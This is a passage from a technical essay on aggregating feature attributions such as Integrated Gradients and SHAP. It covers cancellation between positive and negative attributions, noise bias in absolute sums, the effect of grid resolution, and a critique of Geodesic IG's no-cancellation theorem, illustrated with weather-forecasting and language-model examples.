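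Much of the disagreement about cancellation comes from mixing these up. Ballandies and colleagues write that a variable with large positive attributions in some places and large negative ones in others is important, even if its signed sum is near zero. This is true of local dependence, which is what matters for their application, a scheme for paying weather station owners. Each station measures the weather at one place, and its owner should not lose the payment because someone elsewhere supplies a value that pushes the forecast the other way.

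A variable whose attributions nearly cancel is not necessarily important as a whole. To check their ranking of variables, Ballandies and colleagues replaced each variable's entire field with its climatological mean and recorded how much the forecast error changed. The error can't change by more than the forecast does. So if the variables did not interact, a variable's result on this test could not exceed the size of its signed sum, and the result for wind in the city example would be at most 0.2 °C. Such a test can favour the absolute sum for other reasons, including interactions, but it can't confirm that a variable with nearly complete cancellation is important.

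Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) drew the opposite conclusion in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, that heavy cancellation is a sign of unimportance. They studied how individual training examples influence a model through its parameters. One of their models, a small classifier of news articles, had 21,222 parameters outside its word embeddings, of which 102 were biases, the constants that a network adds at each layer. Summed over all training examples, the sizes of the gradients came to 627,206 for the biases and 559,142 for the weights. By that measure, the biases would be slightly more important. But the biases moved by only 0.74 during training, compared with 4.37 for the weights, because different examples pushed the biases in opposite directions.

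Yeh and colleagues concluded that the biases did not matter much and left them out of the influence score, which then identified influential examples better. Removing the examples it rated most helpful and retraining lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer by an average of 0.065, compared with 0.036 when the score included the biases. Removing the examples it rated most harmful raised confidence by 0.046, compared with 0.011. The sum of sizes therefore gave the worse ranking here. This fits the distinction above, since they were asking about the net effect of training on the model.

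They also used the amount of cancellation to decide which layers of a network give good influence scores, and recommended the first. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested that rule on larger language models in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They added noise to the training data of eight standard language tasks, removed the 30% of examples that the scores rated worst, and retrained. A layer's cancellation did not reliably predict how well its scores worked, and the middle attention layers did better than the first. I read this as a warning against treating $c_v$ as a measure of quality, since $c_v$ describes how the terms of a sum relate to each other, and whether cancellation is a problem depends on what the sum is for.

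In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) explain video classifiers with a score that penalizes cancellation. Each patch of a frame receives a contribution from every layer of the network. They point out that a signed sum near zero can mean either that no layer contributed evidence or that the layers contributed opposing evidence. They therefore multiply the patch's score by the square of $|S|/M$, which is $1 - c$. Under this rule, pressure in the city example would keep only 28% of its signed sum, and wind would keep almost nothing. This suits a map of the evidence that clearly supports a label, but it would be a poor way to decide which weather instruments to keep.

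### Why attributions have mixed signs

Mixed signs are normal in weather data. Higgs and colleagues note that weather and climate reflect a balance between competing tendencies, such as processes that stabilise the atmosphere and others that destabilise it.

A model's output often depends on the difference between a variable's values in two places. Differences in pressure drive wind, for example. Suppose a model's wind forecast rises by 0.5 m/s for every hectopascal by which the pressure in region A exceeds that in region B. If the pressure one day is 10 hPa above average in both regions, A gets an attribution of +5 m/s and B gets −5 m/s. The signed sum is correctly zero, because raising the pressure equally in both regions leaves the difference unchanged. If the pressure the next day is 10 hPa above average in A and 10 hPa below average in B, both attributions are +5 m/s. The absolute sum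 is 10 m/s on both days, but the cancellation fraction falls from 1 to 0, so a variable's cancellation fraction can change completely from one forecast to the next.

Attributions can also differ in sign because the anomalies do. If a forecast rises with the temperature in two regions, and one is warmer than average while the other is colder, their attributions have opposite signs. This happens very often when the baseline is the climatological mean, since every location is sometimes above its own average and sometimes below it.

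Mixed signs also appear in a test case with known true contributions. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature anomalies at 458 grid points. They defined the output as a sum of 458 functions, one for each point, so there were no interactions between points. In one sample, the output was 0.066, with positive contributions from the eastern tropical Pacific, the southern Pacific and the southeastern Indian Ocean, and negative contributions from the Atlantic.

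A neural network trained on these data predicted 0.080 for that sample, and its IG map had the same pattern of signs as the true map, with a correlation of about 0.8 between the two. The mixed signs therefore came from the function itself rather than from IG. The plain gradient had the opposite sign to the true contribution in both the Pacific and the tropical Atlantic. This suggests that the water was colder than average in both places, and that the cold raised the function's output in one and lowered it in the other. Sea surface temperature is the only variable here, so its signed sum is the output, 0.066, and you can't tell from that number that the two oceans had opposite effects.

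The closest example from a real weather model is the humidity forecast for Zurich, in which temperature had attributions of both signs. Koprolin and colleagues repeated the analysis with RISE, which hides random parts of the input and needs no gradients, and found that it highlighted similar regions. The pattern is therefore less likely to be an artefact of IG's path from the baseline.

### Importance over many forecasts

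Whether the sums are signed or absolute, measuring how important wind is to a model in general, rather than in one forecast, also requires choosing how to combine the sums from different forecasts.

Averaging signed sums across forecasts can give every variable an average of zero, however strongly the model relies on it. This happens in a linear model with the climatological mean as the baseline, because each input's anomalies, and therefore its attributions, average to zero over the period that defines the mean. An analyst can avoid this by taking the absolute value of each forecast's signed sum before averaging, or by averaging the absolute sums. These two averages can still disagree. On the day when the pressure was 10 hPa above average in both regions, pressure would add nothing to the first and 10 m/s to the second.

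## What is lost when absolute values are summed?

An absolute sum shows wind's 9.8 °C, but absolute sums no longer add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline output. In the city example, the three absolute sums total 14.8 °C, while the forecast is only 3.8 °C above the baseline output.

### A floor but no ceiling

By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is never greater than the sizes of its terms added together. Combined with completeness, this gives

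$$|F(x) - F(x')| = \Big|\sum_{v,l} A_{v,l}\Big| \le \sum_{v,l} |A_{v,l}| = \sum_v M_v .$$

The two sides are equal only if no two attributions have opposite signs. Otherwise they differ by twice the smaller of the overall positive and negative totals, just as for a single variable. In the city example, all the positive attributions add up to 9.3 °C and all the negative ones to 5.5 °C, so the gap is 11.0 °C.

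The sum of absolute attributions can be arbitrarily large for a given output change. Take $F = x_1 + K(x_1 - x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The output rises by 1 whatever the value of $K$. The gradients are constant, so the attributions are $1 + K$ and $-K$, and for positive $K$ their absolute values add up to $1 + 2K$. With $K = 1{,}000$, the absolute total is 2,001 for an output change of 1.

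Those large attributions are correct, because this model responds strongly to the difference between its inputs. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that an attribution method can also create such pairs artificially without violating completeness. The absolute total is large either way, so an analyst can't tell from its size alone whether the model or the method is responsible.

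No attribution can be larger in magnitude than the change in its input value times the steepest gradient along the path, so the absolute total can't exceed the sum of these products. But this limit generally grows with the number of input values, and weather models have millions of them.

### Percentages of what?

Researchers often turn absolute sums into attribution shares by dividing each one by the total for all variables. In the city example, wind gets 9.8/14.8, or 66%, pressure gets 20%, and humidity gets 14%. The shares add up to 100% only because of this division.

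The 66% is wind's share of the total size of all the attributions, positive and negative, and not its share of the 3.8 °C change in output. A 66% share of that change would be 2.5 °C, but wind's net contribution is 0.2 °C, or 5%. Pressure accounts for 42% of the change and humidity for 53%.

A variable's share can also change when nothing about that variable has changed. Suppose the model has no interactions and, on another day, the wind is exactly average everywhere. Wind's attributions are then all zero, and humidity's share rises from 14% to 40%, although humidity still contributes the same 2.0 °C. Shares also hide how large the attributions were, because they add up to 100% whether the forecast responds strongly to its inputs or barely at all.

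A total of 100% is also not evidence that the attributions are accurate. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) tested several explanation methods on artificial data with two features of known importance. It normalised the absolute scores so that the two added up to one. None of the methods matched the true importances on average across all the datasets, and some overestimated an irrelevant feature.

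Shares make more sense for dividing up something that already has a fixed size. In their payment scheme, Ballandies and colleagues divide a budget $B$ by giving the station at grid point $g$ the amount

$$p(g) = \frac{|A(g)|}{\sum_{g'} |A(g')|} \cdot B,$$

where $|A(g)|$ is the sum of the absolute attributions of all variables at that point. The payments are never negative and always use up the budget exactly. With a hypothetical $10,000 a month, the top station would receive $1,397 on average and the median station $7.88. Random scores would balance the budget just as well, so whether these payments are fair has to be tested separately, against what happens to the forecast when a station's data are missing.

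### The same attributions on a coarser grid

Merging locations 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, as before, leaves the signed sums unchanged but cuts wind's absolute sum to 0.8 °C. Pressure stays at 3.0 °C and humidity at 2.0 °C, so wind drops from first place to last. With four locations there are two other ways to form pairs:

| Locations merged | Wind | Pressure | Humidity | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
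| None | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Wind, pressure, humidity |
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Wind, humidity, pressure |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Pressure, humidity, wind |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Humidity, pressure, wind |
| All four | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Humidity, pressure, wind |

The three pairings give three different rankings from the same twelve attributions. In the last row each variable has a single cell, so its absolute sum is the absolute value of its signed sum. Choosing between signed and absolute sums is therefore partly a choice of resolution, and the signed sum corresponds to the coarsest one.

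The triangle inequality also proves that splitting cells can never lower an absolute sum. If a cell's attribution $a$ splits into parts $a_1, \dots, a_k$ that add up to $a$, then

$$|a| = |a_1 + \dots + a_k| \le |a_1| + \dots + |a_k| .$$

Adding this up over all cells proves the claim. The sum stays the same only if no cell contains parts of opposite sign.

Mathematicians have a name for the value at the fine end. A signed measure is a rule that gives each region a positive or negative number, such that the number for two separate regions together is the sum of their numbers. Attributions define one, which we can call $\mu_v$, if $\mu_v(R)$ is the sum of variable $v$'s attributions in region $R$. The total variation of the measure is the largest value that

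$$\sum_i |\mu_v(R_i)|$$

can reach over all ways of cutting the map into regions $R_i$. On a finite grid the largest value comes from making every grid point its own region, so $M_v$ is the total variation of $\mu_v$. The positive and negative totals $P_v$ and $N_v$ are the sizes of the two parts into which a standard theorem, the Jordan decomposition, splits any signed measure.

Temperature and wind also exist between the grid points, which raises the question of whether $M_v$ converges as the grid gets finer. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a density over space for neural operators, models that accept the same physical field on grids of different sizes. Halving the grid spacing in one dimension doubles the number of inputs that divide the output change, so each gets less. When Shapley values were multiplied by the number of grid points to correct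 for this, they approached a single curve as the grid went from 32 to 128 points. The paper also proves a version of completeness that doesn't refer to a grid. If smooth masks overlap so that their weights add up to 1 everywhere, the IG attributions of the masked regions add up to the output change.

This suggests that if the density is positive over one broad area and negative over another, the absolute sum $M_v$ stops changing noticeably once the cells are much smaller than those areas, but it can keep growing if the sign alternates at ever smaller scales. Cells can also be too large, because grouping grid points can hide narrow spikes, as Stiller and colleagues warn. In one of their tests, a spike revealed that the model was passing the input at the forecast point straight through to the output, although the true output there depended on a point upstream.

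Coarser input data can also change attributions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) trained a classifier on data with merged race categories and found that the average SHAP value of race fell under every merging strategy compared in that test. Merging race into white and non-white lowered the average only slightly, but race was then the most important feature for far fewer people. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a much smaller effect for a random forest that was trained on census income data and then frozen. Grouping ages into bins barely changed the feature ranking. With LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, rerunning the explanation changed the ranking more than binning did.

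The second result offers little reassurance about merging locations. A person has only one age, so age has one attribution before and after binning, with no terms that could cancel. When the attributions of a whole field are merged, the result depends on how their signs are handled, so merging can reorder variables even if the model and its inputs stay the same.

Each cell should cover the values that could realistically be missing or wrong together, such as those around one station or in a satellite's whole field of view. Without interactions, an absolute sum is the range of forecasts an analyst can produce by replacing chosen values, and larger cells leave fewer choices. For example, if locations 1 and 3 have to be replaced together, and so do 2 and 4, replacing wind values can move the forecast over a range of only 0.8 °C. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes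 a similar trade-off for image classifiers. Coarse grids favour diffuse cues, while fine grids capture local cues better but may become noisy when the regions get too small.

### Small errors add up

Noise is a problem because an absolute value turns every error around zero into a positive number. Suppose the true attributions at $n$ locations are zero, and each computed value has an independent error $\varepsilon_l$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The average size of one such error is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$, so

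$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_l |\varepsilon_l|\Big] = n s \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\, n s, \qquad \text{while} \qquad \operatorname{sd}\Big(\sum_l \varepsilon_l\Big) = s\sqrt{n} .$$

The absolute sum grows in proportion to the number of locations, while the signed sum grows only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 locations and errors of 0.001 °C, the absolute sum is about 8 °C, and the signed sum is typically within about 0.1 °C of zero.

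Suppose the model in the city example also received humidity at 10,000 distant points that had no effect on the forecast, and the computed attributions there had these errors. Humidity's absolute sum would rise from 2.0 to about 10.0 °C, overtaking wind's 9.8 °C as the largest, while its signed sum would still be about 2.0 °C. The completeness gap would be around 0.1 °C, under 3% of the output change, so the usual numerical check would probably not catch the problem.

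Repeating the calculation with fresh errors wouldn't reveal this bias either. The standard deviation of the absolute sum in this example is only 0.06 °C, so the sum would come out close to 8 °C every time. A ranking can therefore be stable and still be biased by noise.

The bias comes almost entirely from locations where the true attribution is no larger than the error. The average absolute value is 17% too high when the true value equals the error's standard deviation, but less than 1% too high when it is twice as large, because errors in the two directions then nearly balance. Weather models have many locations with attributions small enough to be affected, since attributions tend to shrink with distance from the forecast point. Ballandies and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.81 and −0.92 between distance and importance in the two models they tested.

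Variables with many values therefore tend to get larger absolute sums for reasons unrelated to the weather. If one variable has a single surface field and another has fields at 37 pressure levels, the second variable's absolute sum contains 37 times as much noise, provided the errors are of similar size. On grids of 10,000 points with the errors above, the noise adds up to 8 °C for the first variable and 295 °C for the second. The typical errors in their signed sums are 0.1 and 0.6 °C. The same thing can happen in a language model when one part of a prompt has many more tokens than another.

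Dividing by the number of values would remove this advantage, but it would also penalise a variable that matters a lot in a few places and nowhere else. Comparing fields of equal size avoids the problem. Ballandies and colleagues did this when they ranked 24 fields on the same grid. Using 8 integration steps instead of 50 gave the same agreement with their ablation tests in every case they checked, so numerical error evidently did little harm there. Their result doesn't extend to a ranking that pools many levels into one variable.

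Independence matters only for the signed sum. The expected absolute sum is $0.8ns$ even if neighbouring errors are related, because expectations always add. But if all 10,000 errors were identical, the signed sum would have a standard deviation of 10 °C, as bad as the absolute sum's bias. Errors in IG come from gradients at the same few points on the path, so neighbouring errors are probably related, and the $\sqrt{n}$ figure is optimistic.

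The size of the errors depends on the method. Stiller and colleagues compared several methods on a one-dimensional equation for fluid flow, with the error normalised so that a method returning only zeros would score 1. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, had an error of 0.05 with 64 grid points, 0.32 with 256 and 28 with 1,024. Its correlation with the reference values fell from 0.999 to 0.05. IG's error also rose, but only from 0.04 to 0.32. An absolute sum of the KernelSHAP values on the finest grid would consist mostly of sampling error. More model runs would reduce that error but require more compute.

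For IG, Feng and colleagues removed the numerical part of the error by building a graph network entirely out of polynomials. With $L$ nonlinear blocks, $2^{L-1}$ well-chosen points on the path give the exact integral, apart from rounding, so three blocks need four points. This doesn't help with an existing weather model, whose layers are not polynomials.

Merging cells also reduces noise. If $k$ cells with independent errors are merged into one, the noise in the absolute sum falls by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so merging blocks of 10 by 10 cells would reduce the 8 °C to 0.8 °C. A broad area of positive attribution would keep its full sum, but real contrasts within a block would be lost.

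An analyst can also measure the noise before interpreting a ranking. In the study with binned ages, the researchers first recorded how much each explanation moved when they changed nothing, and didn't count any smaller effect of binning as evidence. IG gives the same answer each time, so an analyst would have to vary the number of steps instead. The change in $M_v$ between $m$ and $2m$ steps can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes in the variable's attributions. If two variables' absolute sums differ by less than such changes, their order means little.

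### What survives

Taking absolute values destroys some of the properties that justify IG and leaves others intact. Both columns below assume exact attributions.

| Property | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|
| A variable the model does not use scores zero | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetric variables with equal values and baselines score the same | Yes | Yes |
| Networks that compute the same function give the same scores | Yes | Yes |
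| The scores of separate regions add up, on a fixed grid | Yes | Yes |
| Merging locations leaves the score unchanged | Yes | No |
| All scores add up to the output change | Yes | No |
| The score for a sum of models is the sum of their scores | Yes | No |
| The score shows the direction of the effect | Yes | No |

The first property still holds because an unused variable has a gradient of zero everywhere. *Null importance* includes a proof that every IG attribution of such a variable is zero, and that any average or other aggregate of their absolute values is also zero. Symmetry still holds too. If swapping two fields never changes the output, and their values and baselines are the same, their attributions match at every location, and so do the absolute values.

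An unused variable is guaranteed a score of zero, but a variable with a score of zero may still be used, even when the score is an average of absolute values over an entire dataset. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function of two features whose data all lie on a ring. The function depends on both features, yet the first has a SHAP value of zero at every point of the ring. They made the effects cancel by choosing the function's values at points off the ring, where SHAP also evaluates it.

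Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, which brings in the missing combinations. They prove, for SHAP but not for IG, that a feature whose value is zero at all such combinations can safely be dropped, and that a small average absolute value guarantees a small effect.

Additivity over models fails whenever two models disagree about a sign. Say one model gives the wind at some location an attribution of +2 °C and another gives it −2 °C. The attribution for the average of the two forecasts is zero, while the average of the two absolute values is 2 °C. In general,

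$$M_v(F + G) \le M_v(F) + M_v(G),$$

so a variable can look unimportant for the average forecast of an ensemble although every member depends on it. The same applies to an output that averages the forecast over a region. An analyst can't obtain its absolute sums by averaging those for the individual grid points, and has to add up the signed attributions first.

Summing absolute values most obviously loses the direction of an effect. If all of humidity's attributions in the city example changed sign, humidity would lower the forecast by 2.0 °C instead of raising it, but its absolute sum would still be 2.0 °C.

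Summing absolute values discards the sign of the finished attribution. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this sign from the sign of the gradient at a single point on the path, which a small perturbation can flip. In its comparison, the two methods that ignored the gradient's sign and took the direction from changes in the output gave the most faithful and stable explanations. Putting the gradient's sign back into one of them made it worse.

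Even the sign of the final attribution isn't useful for every purpose. Ballandies and colleagues paid stations by absolute attribution but kept the signed values to look for owners who exaggerate their measurements. Detectors based on signs did about as well as chance. The best unsupervised detector compared scores during an attack with scores from before it.

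## Can attributions be computed so that they do not cancel?

Some researchers have tried to change the attributions themselves so that they cancel less when added, rather than choosing between a signed and an absolute sum.

### Cancellation inside a single attribution

An absolute value comes too late if positive and negative effects have already cancelled within one attribution, as they do when a model's output rises along the path and then falls back. For $F = x(1 - x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the gradient $1 - 2x$ is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second:

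$$A = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0 .$$

The signed sum and the absolute sum are then both zero.

Effects inside a language model can also offset each other within one score. Activation patching tests whether a component causes a behaviour by replacing its activation with the value from a different prompt, rerunning the model and measuring how much the output changes. This needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. *AtP*, the 2024 study that found cancellation across prompts, also describes cancellation within a single prompt, where a neuron's direct effect on the output offsets its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true effect is 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 11% too large, it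 becomes −9.99 and the total drops to 0.01, which makes the neuron look a hundred times less important than it is.

This was checked on three neurons that attribution patching had badly underrated in a 12-billion-parameter model that had to name Barcelona's country. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so most of it must have been offset. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain why the method underrated it.

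Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the gradient calculation once for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. If a blocked layer carried part of a neuron's indirect effect, the direct and indirect effects no longer cancel, and the neuron's attribution is no longer close to zero. This requires one extra backward pass per layer. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because how nearly the effects cancel depends on the prompt.

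Later work has mostly tried to make the estimate of the net effect more accurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a second-order term that accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation changes. For $F = x(1 - x)$, attribution patching from $x = 0$ estimates an effect of 1, and the second-order term of −1 corrects this to 0, the true effect. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a version that applies the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead measures a few components exactly and uses their errors to correct the other estimates. In a 9-billion-parameter model, this lowered the error on single prompts by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Both methods can find a component whose effect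 was wrongly estimated as small, but they don't separate the positive and negative contributions when the net effect really is zero.

### Choosing a different path

There is no strong reason to think that IG's straight line is the best path through a complicated model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives an example in which an image classifier's output hardly changed after the first 30% of the path from a black image, yet the gradients stayed large. Individual pixels can still accumulate positive and negative attributions on such a stretch that sum to almost zero across the image.

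Salek and Enguehard take this further in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*. Their method, Geodesic IG, replaces the straight line with a geodesic, which here means a shortest path. They measure length by how much the model responds along the way:

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big|\nabla F(\gamma(t)) \cdot \gamma'(t)\big|\, dt .$$

The expression inside the absolute value is the rate at which the output changes, so $L$ is the total distance the output travels, up and down. $L$ can't be smaller than $|F(x) - F(x')|$, and it equals that value if the output never reverses direction.

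Completeness holds for every path, so it can't favour one over another. Salek and Enguehard therefore add an axiom, which they call No-Cancellation Completeness:

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')| .$$

A complete method satisfies this axiom only when no two of its attributions have opposite signs. The axiom covers cancellation between attributions but not within a single attribution. For $F = x(1 - x)$, the only attribution is 0 and the output change is 0, so IG satisfies the axiom even though positive and negative contributions cancelled along the path.

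The paper's main theorem is that, under mild conditions, a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic. If this were true, an analyst could remove cancellation between inputs by finding the shortest path.

### A linear counterexample

The theorem fails for one of the simplest possible models. Let $f = 2x - y$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. The gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so whatever route a path takes,

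$$A_x = \int 2\, dx = 2, \qquad A_y = \int (-1)\, dy = -1 .$$

The absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by 1. No path satisfies the axiom, even though the model is smooth, its gradient is never zero, and a shortest path exists. The straight line is a shortest path because the output rises steadily along it, so its length is 1, the smallest possible.

Salek and Enguehard mistakenly assume in their proof that a geodesic always moves parallel to the gradient. If it did, each input's contribution at each moment would be the square of its partial derivative times a common factor. Squares are never negative, so the contributions would all have the same sign and couldn't cancel. But the path also has to end at the input. If it starts from (0, 0) and follows the gradient (2, −1), $x$ rises and $y$ falls, so it never reaches (1, 1). It does reach the right output at (0.4, −0.2), with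 attributions of 0.8 and 0.2 that don't cancel, but they explain that input instead of (1, 1).

Salek and Enguehard acknowledge a technical defect in their measure of length: it assigns zero length to movement at right angles to the gradient. They suggest adding a small constant so that movement in any direction has some length. The theorem still fails with this change. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the straight line becomes the only shortest path, and it still gives attributions of 2 and −1.

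The converse is false too. For $f = x + y$ and the same two points, every path gives attributions of 1 and 1, so every path satisfies the axiom, including one that overshoots to (2, 2) and comes back. That path has length 6, while the shortest possible length is 2. Here the proof wrongly infers from the sign of an integral that the integrand never changes sign.

Using a method without paths wouldn't prevent cancellation unless the method also gave up other axioms. The model $2x - y$ is the sum of two models, $2x$ and $-y$. By the dummy axiom, an input that a model doesn't use gets zero, so by completeness $x$ gets 2 in the first model and $y$ gets −1 in the second. Linearity then requires 2 and −1 for the combined model. No-Cancellation Completeness is therefore incompatible with completeness, linearity and dummy together. Shapley values satisfy all three, so they also give 2 and −1.

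The same is true of any model without interactions, because each attribution is then the change in that input's own function, whatever the path. In the city example without interactions, no path can reduce the absolute total of 14.8 °C to the output change of 3.8 °C. Salek and Enguehard compare their axiom to a ledger without hidden offsetting transactions, but offsetting transactions can be real, as when a company earns 2 and spends 1. Some cancellation is likewise part of how the model computes its output, so a method that removed it would misdescribe the model.

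### When the path does matter

When inputs interact, the choice of path can change how much the attributions cancel. Suppose a model forecasts rain as $F = m(1 - s)$, where $m$ is moisture and $s$ is the strength of a warm layer of air that stops moist air from rising. The baseline is dry with no warm layer, (0, 0), and today is moist with a strong warm layer, (1, 1). The forecast is zero in both cases.

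| Path | Moisture | Warm layer | Absolute sum | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| First moisture, then warm layer | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| First warm layer, then moisture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Along the straight line, the forecast is $\alpha(1 - \alpha)$, the same curve as in the opening example. The last path is the geodesic, and it satisfies the new axiom because the forecast stays at zero along the whole path.

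The geodesic's attributions aren't obviously better. If the warm layer disappeared and the moisture stayed, the forecast would rise from 0 to 1. An attribution of zero for the warm layer doesn't reflect this, while IG's −1/2 at least shows that the layer held the rain back. The geodesic avoids cancellation here because it doesn't pass through any state in which the model would respond.

Some models need no special path to avoid cancellation. If the output never falls on the way from baseline to input, IG gives no negative attributions, because it satisfies the non-decreasing positivity axiom of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. The absolute attributions then sum to the output change.

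A badly chosen path can even introduce cancellation into such a model. For $F = x_1 x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), every path that doesn't double back gives two attributions between 0 and 1, but a path through (2, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 2) gives −2 and 3. Lundstrom and colleagues also warn that when only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, a path that doubles back can give that input zero attribution. Completeness rules this out for paths that don't double back. An algorithm that searches freely for a short path could run into both problems.

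### Did the new paths help in experiments?

Salek and Enguehard approximate geodesics. For problems with few inputs, they connect sampled points to their nearest neighbours, weight each link by its ordinary length times the average steepness of the model along it, and look for the path with the lowest total weight. For images, they start from the straight line and adjust it to avoid steep regions without straying too far.

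The first experiment used a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, with a small network trained to predict which crescent a point belongs to from its horizontal and vertical positions. Salek and Enguehard ranked the points by the sum of their two absolute attributions and measured purity, the fraction of the top half that the network had assigned to the upper crescent. They repeated the test at noise levels from 0.05 to 0.65. The area under the curve of purity against noise was 0.531 for the nearest-neighbour version of Geodesic IG and 0.487 for IG. The maximum possible area is 0.60, so average purity was about 89% and 81% respectively, compared with 50% for random ranking. Occlusion, which hides inputs and needs no path, reached 87%.

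Purity is a fairly weak test because it uses only the total of the two absolute attributions. A method that attributed the whole output change to the horizontal position and nothing to the vertical one would rank the points by the size of that change, just as a perfect geodesic would under the theorem. The test can therefore detect cancellation but not an incorrect split between the two positions.

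The crescents also suit the method unusually well. The network's output is nearly flat except for a steep change at the boundary between the crescents. A path can cross that boundary parallel to the gradient, then continue to the input through the flat region, which adds almost nothing to the attributions. The assumption in the proof is then close to true wherever it matters. A linear model has no flat regions, and many weather models probably have few, since a temperature forecast doesn't saturate the way a classifier's confidence does.

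In the second experiment, Salek and Enguehard explained an image classifier's decisions on 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. They masked the pixels with the largest absolute attributions, from 1% to 65% of the image, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The summary score was 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for IG and 0.16 for random attributions. Geodesic IG took about 840 seconds per image and IG about 1 second. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and it covers one classifier and one set of photographs.

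The improvement is fairly large, so avoiding steep regions may well be useful for image classifiers. But the paths used on images only roughly approximate geodesics, so the improvement isn't evidence for the theorem. The optimisation also tended to pull the ends of the path away from the baseline and the input towards flatter regions nearby, so Salek and Enguehard had to add a penalty to keep them in place. If any drift remains, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at two slightly wrong points.

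### Taking the sign from the output

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (ERIG), by Myana, Jha and Wu, keeps the straight path and changes how the inputs share the output change. At step $k$ the output changes by $\delta F_k$, and input $i$ receives a fraction $w_{i,k}$ of it:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\, \delta F_k, \qquad w_{i,k} = \frac{\exp(g_{i,k}^2 / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_{j,k}^2 / \tau)},$$

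where $g_{i,k}$ is the gradient with respect to input $i$ at that step. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the steepest inputs dominate. A small value gives them nearly everything, and a large value divides the change almost equally. The authors found that $\tau = 3$ worked well for several image classifiers.

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ exactly, even with few steps. Squaring the gradient removes its sign, so at each step every input receives an attribution with the same sign as the change in output, $\delta F_k$. An input's total attribution can still be negative if it had most of its weight while the output was falling.

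If the output rises along the whole path, no attribution is negative and the absolute attributions sum to the output change. ERIG then satisfies No-Cancellation Completeness, even for the linear model where no path method does. The table shows the attributions for $f = 2x - y$. It includes IDGI, an earlier method with weights proportional to the squared gradients, and SERIG, a signed version of ERIG that multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient.

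| Method | $x$ | $y$ | Sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, or any other path method | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| IDGI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| ERIG, $\tau = 3$ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |
| SERIG, $\tau = 3$ | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.46 | 1 |

ERIG avoids cancellation by giving $y$ a positive score, although the change in $y$ lowered the output by 1. This score suits a measure of how sensitive the model was to $y$ while the output rose, but it isn't a contribution in the sense of IG. In the city example, if the forecast rose steadily from the baseline output, ERIG would give positive scores to the wind at all four locations, including the two where it lowered the forecast. SERIG restores the negative score for $y$ but loses completeness.

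Myana and colleagues compared ERIG and SERIG on six image classifiers. SERIG was better at locating objects. The overlap between the highlighted pixels and the object's true outline, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.18 to 0.25 for SERIG and 0.11 to 0.16 for ERIG. ERIG was better at finding the pixels that affected the output. When the researchers revealed an image's pixels in order of attribution, the score for the model's confidence was 0.04 to 0.30 higher with ERIG's order. ERIG's attributions also changed less when the image changed slightly.

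They explain this by cancellation along the path. In their account, the gradient usually keeps the same sign for pixels on the object but keeps changing sign for pixels in the background. SERIG's background contributions therefore cancel, which leaves a cleaner outline. But the model may still respond to those background pixels, and a test that removes or reveals them detects the response. The same cancellation occurs in the opening example, but here it is useful for outlining the object and harmful for finding the pixels that affect the model's output.

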